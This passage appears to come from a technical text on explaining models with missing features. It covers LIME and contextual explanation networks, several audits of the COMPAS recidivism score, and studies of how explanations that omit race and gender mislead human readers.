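LIME fits its surrogate without using the label, so if the baseline is right 99.25% of the time, a surrogate that agrees with it will be right about as often. The flat curve therefore shows that LIME kept matching the baseline, as its designers intended, at least at the inputs it was explaining.

The contextual network's curve instead measures how well a classifier predicts the labels, with a new classifier trained at each subset size. The rising curve means that the classifier got worse. Al-Shedivat and colleagues did not test how well each classifier reproduced the baseline, or run LIME on a model that had lost the same features. The loss of accuracy is a serious drawback for someone who already has an accurate classifier and only wants it explained. The extra computation is small, as training took at most about 20% longer than for a plain network.

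Some of LIME's stability may also be justified. Neighbouring pixels in a digit are strongly correlated, so fidelity may fall as slowly as in the linear example with ten correlated features. This redundancy can't fully explain the stability, because the contextual network's error rose on the same pixels, and redundant pixels don't help once noise has obscured all of them.

A bigger problem is that the score measures error at a single point. Suppose that near some image the baseline's output is a constant plus an equally weighted sum of the changes to 400 pixels. LIME varies every pixel independently, but its explanation may use only $k$ of them. By the formula for uncorrelated features, the surrogate's $R^2$ over the neighbourhood is $k/400$, so with 40 pixels it accounts for a tenth of the variation. At the original image, however, all the changes are zero, so the surrogate gives the right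 output for any $k$. As $k$ decreased, its error curve would stay flat while its $R^2$ over the neighbourhood fell linearly, so Al-Shedivat and colleagues' plots could not have shown this loss.

To settle the matter, one could fit a second surrogate to each input as a control, with an intercept and no attributes, and compare it with LIME's surrogate on fresh samples. These samples must vary the whole input, including the withheld pixels, because otherwise the comparison would miss the effect of those pixels. If LIME's surrogate predicted the fresh samples no better than the constant did, the attributes would have explained nothing, and the flat curve would be due to the intercept. The weights would then show whether LIME was fitting noise. Large weights on noise that changed from one run to the next would confirm the paper's criticism, while weights near zero would refute it.

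It would also help to test both methods on the contextual network, which is well suited to this because its true weights are known. With the context held fixed, the log-odds between two classes are a linear function of the attributes, so LIME should recover the network's weights. Al-Shedivat and colleagues argue that this also holds if the context changes slightly. One could train the network on a random subset of attributes, explain it with LIME and measure the attribution error directly.

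The experiment still shows that a local surrogate's low error at the explained inputs does not indicate whether the features contain any information. Anyone who checks LIME by this error will not notice that most of the features are missing.

The contextual network makes the loss visible mainly to people who have labelled test data. A person who receives a single explanation sees a list of weights and no error curve, though they could perhaps look at the blending proportions. The encoder usually selected a single dictionary entry for confident, correct predictions and often blended several when it made a mistake. Al-Shedivat and colleagues suggest using this blending to spot ambiguous inputs, but did not test whether it increases when attributes are missing.

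### When the network ignores its attributes

The design of the contextual network does not guarantee that its error will rise. The encoder receives the complete image, and in the equations above it also sets the intercepts. It could learn to recognize a 7 by itself and choose a dictionary entry with a large intercept for that digit. The attributes would then be irrelevant, the error curve would be flat, and the explanation would be as uninformative as a LIME surrogate with no weights.

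Al-Shedivat and colleagues describe this failure themselves. When the context predicts the label well and the encoder is powerful, the network may learn one linear model per class, so that the choice of model reveals the label. They say this is encouraged when the context already contains the information in the attributes, or when the attributes are poor predictors. The first condition holds in both experiments, since the pixels come from the image and the words from the review. The second becomes more likely as more attributes are withheld.

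An artificial dataset in which the context alone separates two classes perfectly illustrates the failure. A network with two dictionary entries used each linear model for points from only one class, so neither model's boundary separated the classes, although every prediction was correct.

Their remedy uses the conditional entropy $H(Y\mid\theta)$, which measures how uncertain the label remains for someone who knows the linear model but not the attributes. If it is high, the choice of model reveals little about the answer. They add it to the training objective, which becomes

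$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P\bigl(y_i\mid x_i,\phi(c_i)\bigr)-\lambda\,H(Y\mid\theta).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards entropy. Estimating the entropy involves holding the linear model for one input fixed, applying it to altered attributes and averaging the predictions. If the prediction stays the same when the attributes change, the entropy is low and the penalty is high. On the artificial dataset, the network trained this way learned boundaries that did separate the classes within each context.

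On digits and reviews, the entropy term had little effect on accuracy until it was about ten times as large as the prediction loss. It also made the network rely more on its attributes. Al-Shedivat and colleagues measured this reliance as the percentage by which the attributes reduce the error of predicting from context alone. Without the entropy term, the reduction was 10% to 20% on digits and 40% to 60% on reviews, and they conclude that the explanations are meaningful even without the term.

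The figure for digits is less reassuring than the paper suggests. Taken literally, it means that a network with an error of 0.76% would have an error of only 0.84% to 0.95% without its attributes. The paper calls its measure a lower bound, so the true figure may be higher. But if the encoder can recognize digits almost unaided, a network trained on a few random pixels could have relied on it and kept its error low. The rising curve shows that this did not happen. The paper doesn't explain why, or say whether the entropy term was used in the subsampling test. With other training settings, the contextual network might have produced a flat curve too.

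Even when a network uses its attributes, their weights do not show everything that influences a prediction. Al-Shedivat and colleagues acknowledge that the step from context to weights "is still uninterpretable". Suppose paved roads are a sign of wealth, but the survey in Uganda has no question about roads. The encoder can detect roads in the satellite images, so their effect may appear as a different weight on the water supply. The weights would correctly describe how the network used the survey answers, but a reader would not learn from them that roads mattered.

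This way of adapting a model is now common well beyond explanation. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, a review that Xing co-wrote, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe a general scheme in which a system maps a context $c$ to parameters $\theta(c)$ and then predicts from $f(x;\theta(c))$. The scheme covers regressions whose coefficients vary with circumstances and language models that adapt to a prompt. For linear predictions with fixed features and a squared-error loss, they prove that adapting the parameters is equivalent to one regression on joint features of the inputs and the context. A model that looks linear in one explanation therefore models interactions between attributes and context, like the product of two features in the linear section.

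### A guarantee that is empty for two classes

Al-Shedivat and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee that the attributes matter. Suppose the network's expected accuracy is at least $1-\varepsilon$ and the conditional entropy $H(Y\mid\theta)$ is at least $\delta$. Their Proposition 4 states that the attributes then raise the expected accuracy, compared with a guess from $\theta$ alone, by at least

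$$\frac{\delta-1}{\log|\mathcal{Y}|}-\varepsilon,$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of classes and the entropy is in bits.

The bound can be strong for the ten digits. If the linear model gives no information about the digit, $\delta$ is $\log_2 10=3.32$, and with $\varepsilon=0.01$ the attributes must contribute at least 69 percentage points of accuracy. The bound is positive whenever $\delta$ exceeds about 1.03.

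With two classes, however, the entropy cannot exceed 1 bit, so the fraction is at most zero and the bound is at most $-\varepsilon$. The bound holds even if the attributes contribute nothing, so it is uninformative for the film reviews and the poverty predictions.

The problem comes from a shortcut in the proof, which starts from Fano's inequality:

$$h(P_e)+P_e\log(|\mathcal{Y}|-1)\ \ge\ H(Y\mid\theta).$$

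Here $P_e$ is the error of a guess from $\theta$ alone, and $h(P_e)$ is the entropy of whether that guess is wrong. The proof replaces $h(P_e)$ with its maximum of 1. With two classes, the other term on the left is zero, so the resulting inequality gives no information about $P_e$. Keeping $h(P_e)$ gives a useful bound. If $\delta=0.9$, then $h(P_e)\ge0.9$, so $P_e$ is at least 0.316. For a network with an error of 5%, the attributes must then contribute at least 27 percentage points of accuracy.

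The same calculation suggests that the survey answers added little accuracy in the poverty example. Al-Shedivat and colleagues estimated the conditional entropy at about 77% for one of the two linear models and 72% for the other. They argue that these high values, together with the network's accuracy, justify confidence in the explanations. But an entropy of 0.77 bits corresponds to a class split of roughly 77 to 23, and 0.72 bits to a split of 80 to 20. Someone who knew only which linear model the encoder had chosen could therefore guess the class with an error of 20% to 23%. The network's error was 18.5%, so the survey answers would have improved accuracy by only about one to four points.

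This comparison is rough because the entropies are approximate and a logistic regression on the satellite images alone had an error of 37.5%, so it is doubtful that the choice between two models could reveal so much. Still, the attributes can contribute little even when the entropy seems close to the maximum.

### Later tests with fewer named features

The subsampling experiment seems to have no published replication. The public code repository, *Contextual Explanation Networks (CEN)*, is marked as under construction. More recent work has focused on the underlying problem, that a network can bypass its named features.

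*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) comes closest to repeating the test. It studies networks that predict named concepts and use them to predict the answer, but also have a side-channel, an unnamed route from the input to the answer that plays much the same role as the encoder's intercepts. The experiment removed more and more concepts and tracked how much the network still relied on the rest. If this reliance falls to about zero, correcting a concept by hand no longer changes the answer.

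The outcome depended on dropout, which switches off the side-channel at random during training so that the network cannot rely on it. With a dropout rate of 0.8, the network stayed interpretable by the paper's criterion with only about 10% of its concepts. With a rate of 0.1, it stopped being interpretable once only about 60% were left. Measuring reliance on the side-channel is more informative than measuring error alone, because a network with a good side-channel could keep its error low even as concepts were removed. The result also suggests that the contextual network would need a stronger entropy term when it has fewer attributes.

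Such a penalty can reduce accuracy. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) found that networks trained only for accuracy made heavy use of the side-channel. Penalizing this use made them rely more on the named concepts and respond more when someone corrected one. Flexible networks could reach high accuracy without the side-channel if the concepts were sufficient for the task. Otherwise, the developer had to choose how much accuracy to give up for an explanation that the network actually uses.

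## COMPAS risk scores audited without all the inputs

Unlike Al-Shedivat and colleagues, who withheld features themselves, people who try to explain COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) do not know which features they are missing. This commercial tool scores the risk that a defendant will commit another crime, and courts in the United States use it in decisions such as pretrial release. Its developer, Northpointe (now equivant), does not publish the formula. Outsiders have tried to work out from public records whether the score depends on race, but those records lack some of the score's inputs.

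### ProPublica's regression

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them with court and jail records by name and date of birth. The general score runs from 1 to 10, and Northpointe designed it to predict a new offence within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants that predicts who received a medium or high score (5 or more). The regression uses race, sex, three age groups, the number of prior offences, whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

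Being black had a coefficient of 0.477. ProPublica concluded that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after controlling for the other features. For the score that predicts violent crime, the figure was 77%.

The 45% figure applies to one type of defendant. For a white man aged 25 to 45 who is charged with a felony, has no priors and does not reoffend, the regression gives a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score. For a black man with the same record, it gives 25.9%, which is 45% higher in relative terms. If both men had five priors, the chances would be 45.5% and 57.3%, so the black man's would be 26% higher.

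This regression is a global surrogate, but its coefficient for race cannot be the weight of race in the formula. ProPublica reported in the accompanying article, *Machine Bias*, that race is not one of the 137 questions behind the COMPAS scores. Northpointe told the reporters that the formula includes factors such as education and whether a defendant has a job, but the public records contain neither. If these factors are correlated with race, omitted-variable bias will shift part of their effect onto the race coefficient.

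Northpointe objected that the regression was misspecified. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replies that the regression was meant to test whether race was related to high scores after controlling for other variables, and that those variables could not explain the racial gap in scores. This defends a claim about association, but it does not show which part of the formula produced the gap, and a different set of controls might shrink it.

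ProPublica's best-known finding is that, among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. The missing inputs do not affect these rates, because calculating them requires only scores, outcomes and race.

### Comparing the score with the outcome

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for auditors who have scores, outcomes and some of the features but cannot query the model. The auditor trains a surrogate model to imitate the score and an outcome model to predict what each person actually did, using the same people and features for both. If the surrogate gives a feature more weight than the outcome model does, the score may overstate the risk associated with that feature.

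The two models must have a form that allows this comparison. Tan and colleagues use a sum of curves, which they build from many short decision trees:

$$F(x)=h_0+\sum_i h_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}h_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

The curve $h_i$ shows how much feature $i$ adds to the prediction at each of its values, and the optional terms $h_{ij}$ represent interactions between pairs of features. Tan and colleagues compare the models by subtracting one model's curve from the other's and calculating a confidence interval for the difference. Both curves must use the same units, so they first rescale any score that is not linearly related to the log-odds of the outcome, which was not necessary for COMPAS.

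They checked the method on two scores they had some information about. The first was a published formula for finding weapons in police stops in New York, which gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. They used it to score 126,457 stops with 40 recorded features. The surrogate recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature a weight of 0.

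The second was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The released data had 16 features, and the police said the score used eight of them. The surrogate gave importance to those eight and none to the rest, which included race and sex. The unused features did help to predict shootings, since the outcome model gave them importance.

These are good results, but in both cases the data contained every feature the score was known to use. They show that the method can reject superfluous features but don't show whether it works when necessary ones are missing.

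On COMPAS, the surrogate and the outcome model related the number of priors to risk in nearly the same way. But the surrogate assigned more risk to black defendants and women, and less to white defendants, than the outcome model did. It also rated defendants aged 18 and 19 as low risk, while the outcome model assigned the highest risk to the youngest defendants. Tan and colleagues list possible reasons for such differences, including too few people in some groups, interactions that COMPAS does not model, and inputs missing from the public data.

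### A test for missing inputs

To find out whether missing inputs were likely, they devised a statistical test. The idea is that if a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, both models will tend to be wrong about the same people. For example, suppose that drug use raises the COMPAS score and also makes reoffending more likely, but the public data do not record it. For a heavy drug user, the surrogate will predict too low a score and the outcome model too low a risk. The test has four steps:

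1. Train the surrogate on the available features and record its error for each person.
2. Train the outcome model on the same features and record its error for each person.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of errors, with a 95% confidence interval.
4. If the interval lies clearly above zero, conclude that the data probably lack an important feature.

A simple case shows what the correlation depends on. Let $u$ be the part of the missing feature that the available features cannot predict, scaled to have variance 1. Suppose that both models fit as well as the available features allow. The surrogate's error is then $au+v$ and the outcome model's error is $bu+e$, where $v$ and $e$ are unrelated to $u$ and to each other. The correlation is

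$$\rho=\frac{ab}{\sqrt{(a^2+\sigma_v^2)(b^2+\sigma_e^2)}}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both positive, $\rho^2$ is the product of the share of the surrogate's error variance that comes from $u$ and the same share for the outcome model.

For COMPAS, the interval for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. Two rank-based measures gave intervals of 0.10 to 0.14 and 0.08 to 0.10. For the New York and Chicago scores and a credit score from LendingClub, no interval extended above 0.03.

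Much of what decides whether someone reoffends is unpredictable, which keeps the correlation low, at about 0.115. Its square is 0.013, so the missing feature could account for all of the surrogate's error variance and only 1.3% of the outcome model's, or for 10% of the surrogate's and 13% of the outcome model's. The test therefore gives evidence that something is missing, but it does not measure how much the score relies on it.

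The surrogate's poor fidelity supports the same conclusion. Its typical error (the root mean square) was 2.01 points on the 10-point scale. The error was 2.11 for a linear model, 2.00 for a sum of curves with interactions, and 2.02 for a random forest, which can fit much more complicated patterns. If the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, always guessing the average would give an error of 2.87, which would mean these models reproduced only about half of the variation.

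Adding 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and training on just 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. Tan and colleagues conclude that missing features were a bigger problem than sample size. Very different models had similar errors, which supports this, although mistakes in the records could also keep the error from falling further. When ProPublica checked 400 of its matches between scores and criminal records, 3.75% were wrong.

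### Limits of the test

In the formula above, the correlation is zero if $b$ is zero, however large $a$ is. The test therefore cannot detect an input that affects the score but does not help to predict the outcome. This is a serious gap in an audit for unfairness, because an auditor would want to find any input that raises people's scores without predicting crime. For example, the COMPAS questionnaire asks how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above the minimum wage. If the answer affected the score but had no relation to reoffending, the test would not detect it.

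*Is your model predicting the past?* (2022) found that the number of prior convictions alone appears to account for all of the COMPAS score's ability to predict reoffending. The score may use many other inputs, but if they add so little accuracy, the test will have difficulty detecting them.

The test also can detect only $u$, the part of the missing feature that the available features can't predict. The predictable part causes omitted-variable bias in the weights but leaves no error for the test to correlate. If age and priors perfectly predicted employment, the test would show no correlation, and the surrogate would match the score but give the wrong weights for age and priors.

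A positive result can occur even when no feature is missing. Both models have the same form, so their errors will be correlated if neither can represent some interaction that affects both the score and the outcome. The random forest's similar error makes this unlikely for COMPAS. Gaps in the records are harder to rule out. If a defendant's file omits earlier arrests in another county, both models' predictions for him will be too low.

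*Distill-and-Compare* also uses notation that leaves it unclear whether the errors are signed. If only their sizes count, the errors could be correlated simply because the same people are hard to predict with both models.

The near-zero results for the other scores are weaker support than they look. In the New York data, the surrogate had practically no error, which left almost nothing to correlate. A more informative check would be to delete one of the eight features that the Chicago score uses and see whether the test detects the omission. Tan and colleagues do not report trying this.

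### Reconstructing the effect of age

Rudin objects to fitting surrogates to these data at all. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that omitted-variable bias from the missing survey answers could make a surrogate misstate the effect of age. They looked for a method that would still work with inputs missing.

They began with Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which gives the violent score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and three subscales. A subscale condenses several questionnaire items into one number. The general score has the same structure but uses partly different subscales. Even after adding probation records to ProPublica's data, Rudin and colleagues had only some of the items:

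| Subscale | Used in | Items available |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | General score | 4 of 4 |
| History of noncompliance | Violent score | 3 of 5 |
| History of violence | Violent score | 8 of 9 |
| Vocational and educational | Both scores | 0 of 12 |
| Substance abuse | General score | 0 of 10 |

Each score thus draws on up to 26 items besides the two ages. equivant's 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances* states that the risk assessment has "six inputs only" and that most of the 137 questions concern a defendant's needs. The company probably counts a whole subscale as one input.

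Rudin and colleagues assumed that the raw score, from which COMPAS derives the 1-to-10 score, has the form

$$\text{score}=f(\text{age})+g(\text{age at first arrest})+\sum_k s_k,\qquad s_k\ge 0,$$

where $s_k$ is the contribution of subscale $k$. Only the two age terms can lower the score. Someone whose first arrest is the current one, and who has the least risky answer to every other question, should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. If the data contain such a person at most ages, the lower edge of a plot of score against age traces the effect of age. A least-squares fit depends on everyone's missing answers, whereas this method needs only one suitable person at each age.

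The edge curves, whereas the guide's formula would produce a straight line. The general score falls by 0.056 points per year of age up to about 33, by 0.033 up to about 50 and by 0.021 after that. The violent score falls by 0.205 per year until about 22 and by only 0.026 beyond 48.

The method's weak point is its assumption that some people at each age gave the least risky answers. Rudin and colleagues could check this for the criminal-history items, but not for the 22 items on work, education and drugs. If hardly any 19-year-olds had the least risky answers about jobs and schooling, the edge would be too high at that age and the curve would look too steep. Missing inputs could then distort this method too, though only where the least risky answers are absent. Rudin and colleagues' curve shows the effect of age as highest at the youngest ages, which contradicts the surrogate of Tan and colleagues.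 Missing survey answers might explain the difference, but only 3% of the people in Tan and colleagues' data were between 18 and 20.

The same reasoning can help identify suspicious scores. In a 2018 preprint of the paper, Rudin and colleagues note that missing risk factors can explain a score that looks too high, but not one that looks too low, because subscales only add to the score. They found people with long records, including one with 40 earlier charges, who had the lowest violence score, and suspected errors in the data that COMPAS received. Age could also explain these scores, since on their curve a 60-year-old starts about 1.6 points below a 25-year-old, which may outweigh a long record.

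### What the age curve implies about race

ProPublica's regression treats everyone between 25 and 45 as the same age, but on the reconstructed curve, the general score falls by 0.87 points over that range. The preprint reports a median age at assessment of 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. If black defendants are also younger within the age groups, some of the effect of age will appear in the race coefficient, even if the score depends only on age.

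Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from the scores and tried to predict the rest from criminal history, with and without race. The table gives the typical error for the general score, in raw points:

| Method | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

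Because race improved the predictions so little, they conclude that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history. They rightly add that an accurate surrogate that uses race does not prove that the score depends on race. By the same reasoning, an equally accurate surrogate without race does not rule out that dependence.

The small improvement is also compatible with a noticeable racial gap. If there were two racial groups of equal size, the reduction in error in the linear model would correspond to a difference of at least 0.22 points between otherwise similar people. On the reconstructed curve, being four years younger has the same effect for someone under 33. A more direct check would be to refit ProPublica's regression with the age curve in place of the three age groups and see how far the coefficient of 0.477 falls.

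Neither analysis can show where any remaining gap comes from. Rudin and colleagues had no data on the vocational and substance-abuse subscales, which they expected to be highly correlated with race. If those subscales make up much of the score, it could disadvantage black defendants through questions about work and education even though it doesn't use race. Criminal history explained surprisingly little of the score that remained after they subtracted the contribution of age, which makes it more plausible that the missing subscales play a large role.

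### The developers' reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for the company in 2020. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote their main points in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. Jackson and Mendoza wrote that the critics had mistaken "a clearly informal description" in the guide for the full technical model, and that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues answered that the description was an equation. They took the remark about transformations as a sign that the score does treat age non-linearly, though Jackson and Mendoza's reply does not confirm their particular curve.

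The company also objected to how Rudin and colleagues tested whether the age curve had captured the whole effect of age. The test compared models with and without age, but both kinds included age at first arrest, which is correlated with age and could have stood in for it. Rudin and colleagues responded that they had found no dependence on age at first arrest.

The company also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the reconstruction had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues repeated the analysis with arrests, the score's relationship to criminal history became somewhat clearer. Their earlier finding that the score depended weakly on criminal history may therefore be partly due to a wrongly measured feature, even though all four items of that subscale had seemed to be available.

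Jackson and Mendoza added that every agency using the scores already has full access to the variables and the scoring process. That access would let an agency check the explanations, but it does not help a defendant. Rudin and colleagues cite a Wisconsin case, *Loomis*, in which reports to the court had to warn that the company used its proprietary rights to keep the weights secret.

### Later analyses of the same data

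Researchers have continued to apply new methods to ProPublica's data. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) concluded that COMPAS uses age and the number of priors but makes virtually no use of gender and ethnicity, although race did affect how far the scores differed from actual reoffending. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) studied the attributions of all reasonable models that imitate the score, to avoid relying on a single, arbitrarily chosen surrogate. But if every model lacks the same inputs, they may all give the same wrong attribution.

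*Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) notes that Northpointe trained the original model on more features than the public data contain. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) still used the usual five: race, sex, age, priors and the degree of the charge.

*Access Denied* (2025) measured the effect of missing inputs on an audit more directly, using a different recidivism dataset from the US National Institute of Justice. Predictions on this data depended on a few strong features, but removing only five to seven features of low importance made the audit's fairness measures unreliable.

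## A bail classifier explained without race and gender

The COMPAS audits could not settle whether race affects the score, because outsiders had no access to the formula. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a bail classifier that uses race and gender, so the answer was known. They gave law students explanations that either included or omitted those two features, and asked whether they would trust the classifier. Most of the students whose explanation omitted race and gender said yes.

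### What the law students saw

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant must wait for trial in jail. The study used records of about 32,000 defendants whom state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. The 37 features include criminal record, current charge, age, race, gender, housing and family. Defendants are labeled risky if they fled or committed a new crime after release.

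Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. They first asked the students which features a classifier should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender topped the list of features to leave out, while earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court topped the list of those to use.

The classifier, by contrast, uses race and gender and ignores the two features that the students most wanted. It consists of nested if-then rules, one of which labels a black man as risky if he does not pay rent. It classified 83% of the defendants in the test data correctly. Because people can read the rules, Lakkaraju and Bastani could also find out what students thought of the classifier when nothing was hidden.

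In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier itself or one of three explanations of it, chosen at random. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it, and why. The instructions warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

| What the group saw | Fidelity | Would trust the classifier | Probable count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% | 1 of 11 |
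| Explanation with race, gender and the two expected features | 98.9% | 10% | 1 of 10 |
| Explanation with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% | 7 of 10 |
| Explanation with the two expected features but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% | 8 of 9 |

The paper reports only percentages, so the table gives the counts that best fit them. These counts add up to 40, which leaves one person unaccounted for.

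### How much 41 people can show

The groups were small, but the main effect was very large. On these counts, 2 of the 21 students whose explanation mentioned race and gender trusted the classifier, compared with 15 of the 19 whose explanation did not. If mentioning race and gender made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned race and gender. They could not have detected the omission from fidelity, which was almost the same for all three explanations.

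The experiment doesn't show that adding the expected features increases trust. Chance alone would favour the group that saw them by at least as much (8 of 9 against 7 of 10) about a third of the time. The percentages are also imprecise, since 7 of 10 is compatible with a true share from 35% to 93%. Lakkaraju and Bastani report that a misleading explanation made people 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier, but this ratio would have halved if one more student had trusted the classifier itself.

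The students had also already said which features they objected to, and this may have made them look for race and gender. People who had not been asked about this might react less strongly.

### How an explanation can do without race

Lakkaraju and Bastani argue that other features can stand in for the withheld ones. Their proof is a yes-or-no version of the earlier two-salary example. Users want the classifier to use $x_1$ and object to it using $x_2$, but the two features are always equal and follow a standard normal distribution. The classifier outputs 1 if $x_2\ge 0$, so an explanation that outputs 1 if $x_1\ge 0$ matches it perfectly.

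Their Theorem 3.2 covers less extreme cases. Let $L(F,G)$ be the share of cases in which two models disagree. An explanation or a model is "acceptable" if it includes the features users expect and none that they object to. The theorem assumes that users trust a classifier $B$ if its explanation is acceptable and disagrees with $B$ in at most a share $\epsilon_+$ of cases. It involves four other models:

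- $E$ is the best explanation of $B$, whatever features it uses.
- $B_+$ is the acceptable model that disagrees least with $B$.
- $E'$ is the best explanation of $B_+$, whatever features it uses.
- $E_+$ is the best acceptable explanation of $B_+$.

Two quantities measure what the restriction to acceptable features costs:

$$\epsilon_R=L(B_+,B),\qquad \epsilon_A=L(E_+,B_+)-L(E',B_+).$$

(The paper prints $\epsilon_A$ with the opposite sign, but its proof needs this one.) The theorem states that if users would reject $B$ on seeing how it works, and

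$$L(E,B)+2\epsilon_R+\epsilon_A\le\epsilon_+,$$

then they will trust $B$ when they see only $E_+$. The proof relies on the fact that two models cannot disagree more often than the sum of their disagreements with a third:

$$\begin{aligned}L(E_+,B)&\le L(E_+,B_+)+\epsilon_R\\&=L(E',B_+)+\epsilon_A+\epsilon_R\\&\le L(E,B_+)+\epsilon_A+\epsilon_R\\&\le L(E,B)+2\epsilon_R+\epsilon_A.\end{aligned}$$

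The third line holds because $E'$ is the best explanation of $B_+$, so $E$ cannot be better. Suppose the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the classifier in 1% of cases, $\epsilon_R$ is 2%, and $\epsilon_A$ is 0.5%. Then some acceptable explanation disagrees with the classifier in at most 5.5% of cases.

Lakkaraju and Bastani expect $\epsilon_R$ to be small when the remaining features reveal the withheld ones, as a postcode may reveal race. But it is also small if the withheld features rarely change the classifier's decision, and this may be the better explanation of their own results. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the proof are not identical but are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. The explanation then agrees with the classifier in a share

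$$1-\frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}$$

of cases. A correlation of 0.9 gives a fidelity of only 86%, and a fidelity of 98.2% requires a correlation of 0.998. Housing, family and criminal record are unlikely to reveal race and gender that precisely. The bail classifier is more complicated than this example, but its race and gender rules probably changed the outcome for only a small share of defendants.

The most trusted explanation was wrong about the classifier's decision for 1.8% of the test data, or roughly 140 of 8,000 people. These errors could still matter a great deal if they mainly involved defendants whose race or gender decided the outcome, because those are the cases the students cared about. Lakkaraju and Bastani did not report who these people were, or how many decisions would change if only a defendant's race or gender were different.

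### Do readers recognize a stand-in?

Someone who knows that a feature is closely related to gender might become suspicious when they see it in an explanation. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). They asked 350 people to predict whether borrowers would repay small loans, with advice from a model biased against women. For some participants the model used gender directly, and for others it used the borrower's university, which could be a women's college.

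When an explanation showed that gender counted against women, participants rated the model 0.89 points less fair than people who saw no explanation. When it showed the university instead, the rating did not change significantly. Some participants justified rejecting a graduate of a women's college by saying that she "didn't go to a good college". Both kinds of explanation led people to accept fewer women, by 13 percentage points with gender and 7 with university, so participants followed the bias even when they recognized it.

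An explanation can also list race and gender without revealing how much they matter. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicts that every black man will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. The model was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than one that predicts everyone will pass. Participants in all three groups saw the candidates' profiles, including race and gender, but no measure of each feature's importance. The second group also saw accuracy figures, and the third saw those figures along with charts and profiles of similar candidates.

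The additional information was correct, but it didn't help anyone judge whether the model was fair. The group shown the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and trusted it more than the group shown the least did. Nobody worked out that the model used only race and gender, but 12 of the 28 people given the shortest explanation noticed some problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the other groups.

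Mentioning a sensitive feature can also cause unjustified suspicion. Kaufman and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, ran several studies of loan models with 818 people. Some participants called a model discriminatory because its explanation listed sex and age, even though its developers had constrained it to approve similar shares of men and women and of older and younger applicants. In another experiment, the researchers explained a biased model with either a simple chart or a more complex one. The complex chart reduced perceived bias by 0.27 standard deviations and increased trust by 0.20, but barely changed how well people understood the model.

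Omissions also seem harder to notice than other faults. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues asked 800 people whether an AI system's written reasoning about a moral question contained an error. Participants reported an error in 39.4% of cases with a missing step, 69.0% of cases with a contradiction, and 15.5% of cases with no error. Written reasoning is a different kind of explanation from a set of rules, but readers of both have to notice that something is missing.

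### Letting users ask about race

Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting users choose which features an explanation covers. A judge could ask how the classifier treats defendants of different races, and the software would return separate rules for each group. They tried this with the six students who had not taken part in the main experiment, and only one trusted the classifier. This is encouraging, but with six people, the true share who would trust it could be anywhere from below 1% to 64%.

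The six students also knew which features to ask about because they had taken part in the survey that identified race and gender as objectionable. The method does not help a user who does not suspect the right feature, or an auditor whose data lack that feature, as with the COMPAS questions about work and education.

Another option is to tell users about the bias directly. Goyal and colleagues told participants that the loan model favoured men, and told some of them which universities were associated with women. Participants given both facts along with explanations rated the model 0.66 points less fair than before and accepted 10 percentage points more women. But their decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people who saw neither explanations nor disclosures, so the disclosures seem mainly to have undone the harm from the explanations.

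Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, report a more favourable result. They asked 48 people to make parole decisions, and in one condition showed them a chart of how much each feature supposedly contributed to an AI system's bias. The gap between the shares of black and white candidates that each participant denied parole averaged 27 percentage points without AI, 19 with AI recommendations and 14 with recommendations and the chart.

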